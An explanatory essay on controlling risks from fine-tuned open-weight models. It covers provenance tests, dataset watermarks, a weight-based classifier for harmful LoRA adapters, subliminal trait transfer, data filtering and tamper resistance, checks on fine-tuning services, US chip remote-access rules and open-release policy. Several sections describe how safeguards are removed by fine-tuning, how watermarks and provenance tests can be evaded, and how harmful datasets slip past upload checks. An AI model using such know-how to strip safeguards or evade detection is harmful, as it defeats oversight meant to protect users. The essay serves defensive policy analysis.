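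When a company runs an adapted model on its own servers, outsiders can query the model but can't inspect its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect model thousands of random text openings and record the next token it chooses for each. They count how often its choices agree with those of a possible parent model and of unrelated control models. If agreement with the possible parent is significantly more frequent than with any control, the test reports a match.

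The team tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true ones. Choosing prompts on which models tend to disagree reduced the number needed to about 500. With more prompts, the test found more true parents but also more false ones, because it began to pick up similarities between unrelated models.

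The test's accuracy also depends on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the matches it reported on a varied set of models were correct. A medical model, for example, may seem to derive from another medical model if all the controls are general chatbots. When the test searched through many possible parents with 3,000 prompts, 5% to 10% of its reported matches were wrong. Almost none were wrong when the team named one suspected parent in advance, so a match with a parent named in advance is much stronger evidence than one found by searching. The test also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it.

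A base model's developer can get much stronger evidence from the order of its training data. Models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle the text, so the probabilities an unrelated model assigns to passages should not follow that order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each suspect model assigned higher probabilities to passages that came later in the base model's training data.

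The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model showing such a strong correlation was about one in 100 million or less. The test took 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The three weakest results came from small models whose further training had badly damaged their general ability, so evading the test meant making the model less capable. The results also suggested that the documentation of one widely used Pythia model names the wrong version of its training data.

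Outsiders can repeat the test only if the developer reveals at least part of the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of material that is already public, such as Wikipedia articles. A developer that did not keep a record of the order cannot use the test.

### Watermarks that survive training

These tests identify a base model, but a dataset's owner needs to know whether someone trained on the dataset. The owner can make this easier to detect by hiding a statistical pattern, or watermark, in the text before releasing it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model can pick up such a pattern during fine-tuning. When the tester had access to the model's weights, the paper's tests detected the pattern at a p-value of 0.00001 with only 5% of the fine-tuning data watermarked.

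More recent methods need only the model's answers. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, mark a dataset as follows:

- They choose 250 random pairs of common words and keep the list secret.
- GPT-5 lightly edits the examples so that the words in each pair appear together more often.
- After a suspect model has been released, they ask it to write 20,000 exam questions.
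- They check whether the secret pairs appear together more often than other pairs of the same words.

If the model never saw the dataset, the secret pairs should do no better than pairs chosen at random. The owner can therefore set the false positive rate in advance, whatever the model's design.

The team watermarked samples of 1,000 questions from three sets of exam questions and used them to train four models with LoRA, so the results apply directly to adapters. They detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% significance level. For the model they studied most closely, 5,000 answers were enough to detect it. When watermarked text made up 3.3% of the training data, they could still typically detect the watermark in all four models, but at 0.7% they could typically detect it only in the two larger ones.

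The 5% level is too loose for screening a whole website, because the test would wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 adapters that were not trained on the dataset. An owner should use a much stricter level before accusing anyone. The edits can also damage the data. In one set, a model used as a judge rated 96% of the answers as keeping their meaning. The other 4% may have changed, which could be unacceptable in a medical dataset.

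An earlier method, TRACE, has a more mixed record. In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrote whole examples with a watermarking model and needed only 100,000 tokens of answers, fewer than 1,000 complete replies, to detect the mark. They reported significant results on every dataset they tried, often by very wide margins, and the mark survived further training on unmarked text. When Huang and colleagues tested TRACE, they detected the mark in only 36 of 60 runs. The data may explain part of the difference, since TRACE's strongest results were on datasets with long written answers rather than multiple-choice questions.

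Watermarks could also help detect distillation. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) adjusts a model's answers as the model generates them. The method uses a stand-in student model to predict which words will leave the most detectable trace in a real student, and it works even if the two students have different architectures. A company that marked its answers this way could look for the trace in a competitor's model, but it could not mark answers it had already sold. Thoroughly rewriting the text can also remove a watermark.

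### How merging, compression and retraining affect the tests

The table summarises what each kind of change does. The entries that say "probably" follow from how the tests work, not from an experiment.

| Test | Merging | Compression | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | No longer matches | No longer matches | No longer matches |
| Comparing weights | Can often identify the parents if samples of them are available | Survives rounding, but removing layers requires a different test | Survives a great deal |
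| Comparing next tokens | Probably harder, because several parents affect the answers | Probably survives mild rounding | Misses some heavily changed models |
| Training order | Survives averaging several fine-tuned versions | Probably survives mild rounding | Weaker, so it needs more queries |
| Dataset watermark | Probably weaker, because other models dilute it | Probably survives mild rounding | Fades as the share of unmarked text grows |

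Ordinary changes to a model seldom erase all of these traces, but someone trying to erase them is more likely to succeed, especially if they know which test an investigator will use.

### Predicting what an adapter was trained to do

Knowing where an adapter came from is not enough to tell what it does, since people can use a harmless adapter to make harmful pictures. Testing an adapter's behaviour takes time, so a hosting site would benefit from a way to spot suspicious adapters from their weights alone.

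Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Ten learned from good replies through ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the others learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply in each pair. Paul reversed the preferences, so some adapters learned to favour harmful replies and others unhelpful ones. Paul then gave a simple classifier the size, shape and direction of each adapter's corrections.

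The classifier perfectly separated the normal adapters from the altered ones, and each type of altered adapter from the others. The adapters trained to favour harmful replies complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the normal ones. But the main test used only 11 adapters, two to five of each type. The normal adapters were also trained with a different method, so the classifier may partly have detected the method rather than the harm. Comparing the two DPO groups avoids this problem, but that test had only five adapters.

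The classifier failed completely on adapters made by a third method, which inserts a steering vector directly into the weights. It scored every one as more normal than any DPO adapter. These adapters made the model write gibberish, so it is unclear whether the classifier would also fail on working adapters of this kind. For now, a site could use such a classifier to decide which adapters to test first, but a good score would not show that an adapter is safe.

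### Subliminal learning

Reading a dataset may not reveal everything a model will learn from it, because another model can pass on a trait through data that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning. In their experiment, they told one model, the teacher, to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student then said "cat" more often than before, although the word did not appear in the lists.

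The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks, and a student that learns to imitate those choices can acquire the preference too. This depends on the two models being built alike. Nature Asia's summary of the published study gives the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student. It adds that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits studied were simple, such as favourite animals and trees.

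The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples per dataset, and it worked with some Qwen and Gemma models but not with Llama 3.1. The effect was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank, which differed between animals, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. In one test, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in the student's training.

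Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. That is reassuring for full fine-tuning, but less so for adapters, most of which use LoRA. Because the effect depends on the prompt, testers could also miss a trait if they use a different system prompt from the one in training.

Someone who reads every example in a dataset can therefore still miss an effect that appears only after training, and software that searches for forbidden words would miss it too. A buyer who knows which model wrote the examples, and what instructions it had, can avoid training the same base model on them. The dataset's manifest should record both facts, because they are hard to discover from the text. The buyer should also test the model after training, with the prompt it will use in practice.

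### Who would sign and who would check

A maker's own manifest is only as reliable as the maker. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service is a more reliable source, because it receives the dataset, does the training and holds the finished adapter. Its signature could confirm which dataset produced which adapter. Nobody can confirm this for an adapter that a hobbyist trains at home, although the hobbyist can still sign it. Signers don't have to reveal their legal names, because they can build a reputation under a pseudonym by always using the same key.

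Hosting sites are the natural place for the first check. Chen and colleagues note that a large site may receive thousands of adapters in a short period, so the checks would have to be automatic. Software could verify the signature and confirm that the adapter fits the base model named in the manifest. For full models, it could also compare the weights with those of the stated parent. At two minutes each, checking 2.9 million models would take one computer about 11 years, or 100 computers about 40 days. The program that loads an adapter should check the signature again, since the user may have got the file elsewhere.

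A disputed accusation needs more than an automatic score. A neutral laboratory could rerun the test, publish the scores of comparable unrelated models and let the accused developer respond. If the weights are secret, both sides could give the laboratory access without publishing them.

Sites should label unsigned files rather than delete them, because most makers have never signed anything and a ban would mainly remove harmless work. A hospital could then refuse to load unsigned adapters, while a hobbyist who wants a new drawing style could accept the risk. Sites might also leave unsigned files out of their recommendations, which would give makers a reason to sign.

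This system most helps people who want accurate records. If researchers find harmful examples in a dataset, they can use signed manifests to identify which adapters used that version, so the makers can retrain those adapters and warn users. A licence can stay attached to a file when someone copies it. If a customer accuses a security company of selling an adapter with hidden behaviour, the company can show a court the signed original and a dated record from an independent service, and the court can check whether the customer's copy is different.

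Signatures and provenance records do not stop a person who wants an adapter for writing ransomware. They can get an unsigned copy from a private chat group and load it with software that does not check signatures. Provenance may help investigators later if they seize the file and can match it to one that a known person released.

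## Controlling base models, computing services and uses instead

Someone with an unsigned ransomware adapter still needs a base model to load it into and a computer to run it on, and the adapter harms nobody until they use it. A government could therefore control the model, the computer or the use instead of the adapter. Few companies make the most capable models or the fastest chips, so officials know whom to regulate. Laws on use don't depend on finding the file, but they usually take effect only after somebody has done something wrong.

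### Leaving dangerous material out of a base model

An adapter that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests can reveal only what the model knows. A developer can limit that knowledge by removing text about dangerous subjects from the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter language models they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

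Their software searched every document for terms linked to biological weapons and kept any document with fewer than two. The stricter version discarded all the others, which made up 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version had a small language model review the suspect documents in the final stage, and discarded 5.0% of them. The review took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

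The team then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. When the models could not compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subjects by fine-tuning them on scientific papers. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. That is a hundred times the size of the 3-million-token dataset in the earlier example, but only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text. Fine-tuning on that much text would still cost an attacker far less than training a new model.

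O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker may find it harder to get the data than to do the fine-tuning. Each of their fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two chips, and a longer run would cost little more. But the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and more dangerous material might be harder to collect. Filtering can therefore make a harmful small file harder to remake, because the attacker needs a dataset that teaches the model the missing knowledge as well as a compliant style.

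Filtering does not stop a model from using information someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The researchers reply that someone who can find the passage could also read it, so the model may add little. But a model could still help a beginner by explaining a difficult paper.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn toxicity or a willingness to comply from many sources, whereas precise scientific facts appear in only a few documents. Filtering biology papers would do nothing about the adapter that depicts a real person or the broad misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code.

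### How long the protection lasts

Developers can also train a finished model to resist modification. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says the usual aim is to make removing a safeguard almost as much work as retraining the model. Most methods have fallen far short of that aim. The framework reports that techniques for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have tended to hide the knowledge instead, and that very little further training undid some of the best techniques.

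Tests of these methods can be misleading because the attacker, not the developer, decides how long to keep training. A safeguard that survives 100 training steps may fail at 1,000. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes two well-known methods whose claims of durability no longer held when other researchers repeated the tests with small changes, in some cases only a different random starting point.

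The Deep Ignorance result also looks less secure than it first did. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear. The 10,000-step figure therefore comes from one set of tests and may not hold in others. It is also uncertain whether the result applies to much larger models such as Kimi K3, which has roughly 300 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment.

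Developers seldom publish evidence of what their models can do after harmful fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing this before release by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes. A government could require this test from every developer in its jurisdiction. Officials would then learn what a harmful adapter might enable a model to do while the developer could still delay the release, though the test would not make the model safe.

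### What resistance costs lawful users

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could destroy the model's safeguards by accident. Filtering dangerous subjects out of the model's original training data helps prevent this. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subjects, but it soon disabled circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts how a model processes dangerous material.

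A vaccine laboratory may want to train a model on virology, but a model that resists learning the subject will resist the laboratory's training as well as an attacker's. The keyword filter also discarded much harmless science, because its designers preferred removing too much to missing something. Better filters could reduce that loss, but they would not resolve the conflict over material that both laboratories and attackers want.

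Some methods have broader side effects. Tests of one method, TAR, found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues later left it out of their comparison, partly because it was costly and delicate to use. A developer who publishes a model with these side effects gives everyone a poorer starting point for fine-tuning, and users may choose a competitor's model.

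The conflict is easier to manage for a closed model. Its owner can filter the training data, then let approved biologists use the model to consult a database of the removed material. This makes the main weakness of filtering useful, because the owner decides who gets access to the database.

### Checking customers' fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for customers handles both the dataset and the finished adapter, so it can check more than any hosting site can. It also knows who is paying and can test the adapter before anyone uses it. If the adapter stays on the company's servers, the company can watch for misuse and switch the adapter off.

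A company that fine-tunes models for customers, such as OpenAI, should not only check the uploaded data but also ask the model the same questions before and after training, and look for answers that have become more dangerous. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for modified models, notes that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards and that some harmful datasets pass the checks companies run on uploads. GPT-4o is a closed model, so OpenAI's service must have accepted the 6,000 flawed coding examples that Betley and colleagues used to fine-tune it. Comparing answers can still miss behaviour that appears only with a particular kind of prompt.

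False alarms would be common even with good tests. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful, and a test catches 90% of harmful jobs but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 9 harmful jobs and about 200 harmless ones. A company can reasonably ask the customers who submitted them for an explanation, but closing their accounts automatically would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

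In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics favours controls at the point where AI systems are put to use over controls on chips. It argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. These checks suit closed models well, since their owners run every adapter themselves.

These controls do not reach a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight model on a graphics card at home. Nobody else sees the dataset, and the computer needs no internet connection once the files are on it. When someone rents a chip instead, the cloud company can check the customer's identity and payment, but it usually does not look at what runs on the machine. Requiring it to inspect every file would expose the private data of hospitals, banks and other lawful customers, and a determined attacker could still use a card at home.

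### The American rule on remote access to chips

The United States has recently begun to regulate rented computing, though it is targeting projects much larger than training an adapter. The Bureau of Industry and Security had treated renting out computing power, like remote use of software, as outside the Export Administration Regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in another country. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

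Under a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS will decide licence applications case by case. The rule also rescinded the old entry for model weights.

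The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after it receives the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that centres already providing this much computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt, but systems that generate text, images, video or code are not.

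"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster into several small ones.

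The *s1* team used 16 H100s, about 2% of the threshold. At full speed, 750 H100s could do the arithmetic for the 3-million-token fine-tuning run in under two seconds. A customer training an adapter is therefore very unlikely to exceed the threshold alone, though a data centre might turn one away if its other Chinese customers had already used most of the allowance.

The threshold also permits much more than training adapters. It limits how many chips a data centre provides but not how long a customer uses them. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s could perform nearly 10^25 operations in a year, more than enough to train the 70-billion-weight model from scratch. The rule mainly obstructs projects that need thousands of chips at once, such as training the largest base models or serving them to millions of people.

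Even physical chips get past controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which would be at least several hundred thousand chips. A group that wants to train adapters needs only one chip. For chips that BIS allows into China, a rule (Federal Register, 2026) makes some sales conditional on the buyer screening its customers and blocking unauthorised remote users. This could help BIS find a large customer, but it is a weak way to find someone making an 8-megabyte file.

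### Punishing the harmful use

If someone uses a ransomware adapter to lock a hospital's computers and demand money, the break-in and the extortion are crimes, and would be if the attacker had used a closed model or no AI at all. The prosecutor therefore doesn't have to classify the file or measure how much it helped. These laws also don't burden a security researcher who has a client's permission to test its defences with the same adapter.

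Civil liability could apply to more people. The hospital could sue the attacker and perhaps a cloud company that kept serving him after clear warnings. It would have a weaker case against someone who published a general-purpose coding adapter, since many people used it lawfully. Courts would have to decide how much care to expect from each company, but the prospect of paying damages can make companies more careful before anything goes wrong.

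Punishment comes too late for catastrophic harm. A prison sentence cannot undo a pandemic, and it may not deter somebody who expects to die in the attack or has a foreign government's protection. Damages are limited by what the person responsible owns. If an attack causes $10 billion of harm and that person owns $100,000, a court can recover at most 0.001% of the loss. Compulsory insurance would provide more money from cloud companies and large developers, but an anonymous uploader would not buy it.

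Governments can intervene earlier by punishing attempts, conspiracies and preparation. If the man e-mails a partner about which hospital to attack, police may be able to arrest them before either uses the adapter. Without such messages, his intentions are much harder to prove. NSPC (2025), a national security policy centre, considers it nearly impossible to show from changes in code or model weights what someone knew about a file's eventual use.

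### Whether to restrict open release

If the later controls are weak, a government may prefer to stop dangerous base models from becoming public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these models' risks, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. The remote-access rule fits this argument because it applies to data centres while a model is still in training. By the same reasoning, an export licence for an adapter that thousands of people have already downloaded would come too late.

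In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could carry it out and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. A ban could stop domestic developers from publishing weights, stop people from using foreign ones, or both. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in early 2025 to ban importing AI models from China and exporting them there. In 2026 the White House reportedly proposed banning Chinese open-weight models, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*.

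Large companies and hosting sites would probably obey such a ban. Officials would find it harder to enforce against people who already have copies and companies that use a Chinese model without knowing it. Most models on Hugging Face list no parent model, so a company might have to test the weights of its own chatbot to learn whether it was built from Qwen. Countries without strong developers of their own would also lose some independence. A hospital in Kenya can keep running an open model on its own computers whatever Washington or Beijing decides, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable overnight in June.

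These benefits are part of the case for leaving open release unrestricted. Supporters also say that more people can test a public model and improve its safety, as with open-source software. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can update a flawed program, but nobody can make users delete a flawed model. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* says open models speed up adaptation, citing at least 100,000 models built on Llama, but adds that outside audits can make closed models more transparent too. In January 2025, BIS judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", in a passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*.

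A second argument is that one country's restrictions would achieve little. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer ones. Safer American models would help users who choose a model for ordinary reasons, but would not stop attackers, who would choose the least protected model. China might also restrict releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and control, and that the government had not decided how to balance them.

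Some proposals fall between a ban and no restriction. A Just Security essay proposes assessing each model's risks before release, with independent oversight, and limiting the most dangerous models to approved researchers. According to CEPA, Anthropic opposes the reported ban but wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Either plan would leave most developers free to publish. But the Just Security essay acknowledges that if comparable models are already public, withholding another reduces the risk very little.

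### Comparing the options

| Option | Who must comply | When it acts | Lawful work it burdens | Effect once a capable base model is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and testing base models | Developers within a government's reach | Before release | Fine-tuning on the restricted subjects | Protects only later models |
| Banning open release | Developers, hosting sites and business users | Before release or on import | Research and products that need open weights | Existing copies keep working |
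| Checking hosted fine-tuning | Companies that sell the service | Before anyone uses the result | Customers with wrongly flagged jobs | Attackers can train elsewhere |
| Limiting remote access to chips | Chip exporters and data centres | Before large training runs | Large data centres with Chinese customers | Adapters need too few chips |
| Punishing harmful use | Attackers and companies that help them | Usually after the harm | Very little | Still applies |

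The earliest controls depend most on the base model staying closed or lacking the dangerous ability. If a developer publishes a capable model without effective safeguards, an attacker can fine-tune it privately, and only the law on harmful use still applies in full. Relying on that law may be acceptable for fraud, which courts can punish and victims can often recover from. It is a poor safeguard against a weapon that could kill millions of people, so the argument for testing and filtering before release is strongest for such weapons, even though nobody has shown that the protection lasts.

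Against hacking, delay may be more useful than permanent protection. Hedlin reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. A company that limits a new closed model to trusted defenders may therefore give them about half a year to find and fix software flaws before attackers can fine-tune an open model of similar ability. A hospital that installs the fixes in that time is safer whichever adapter an attacker uses.
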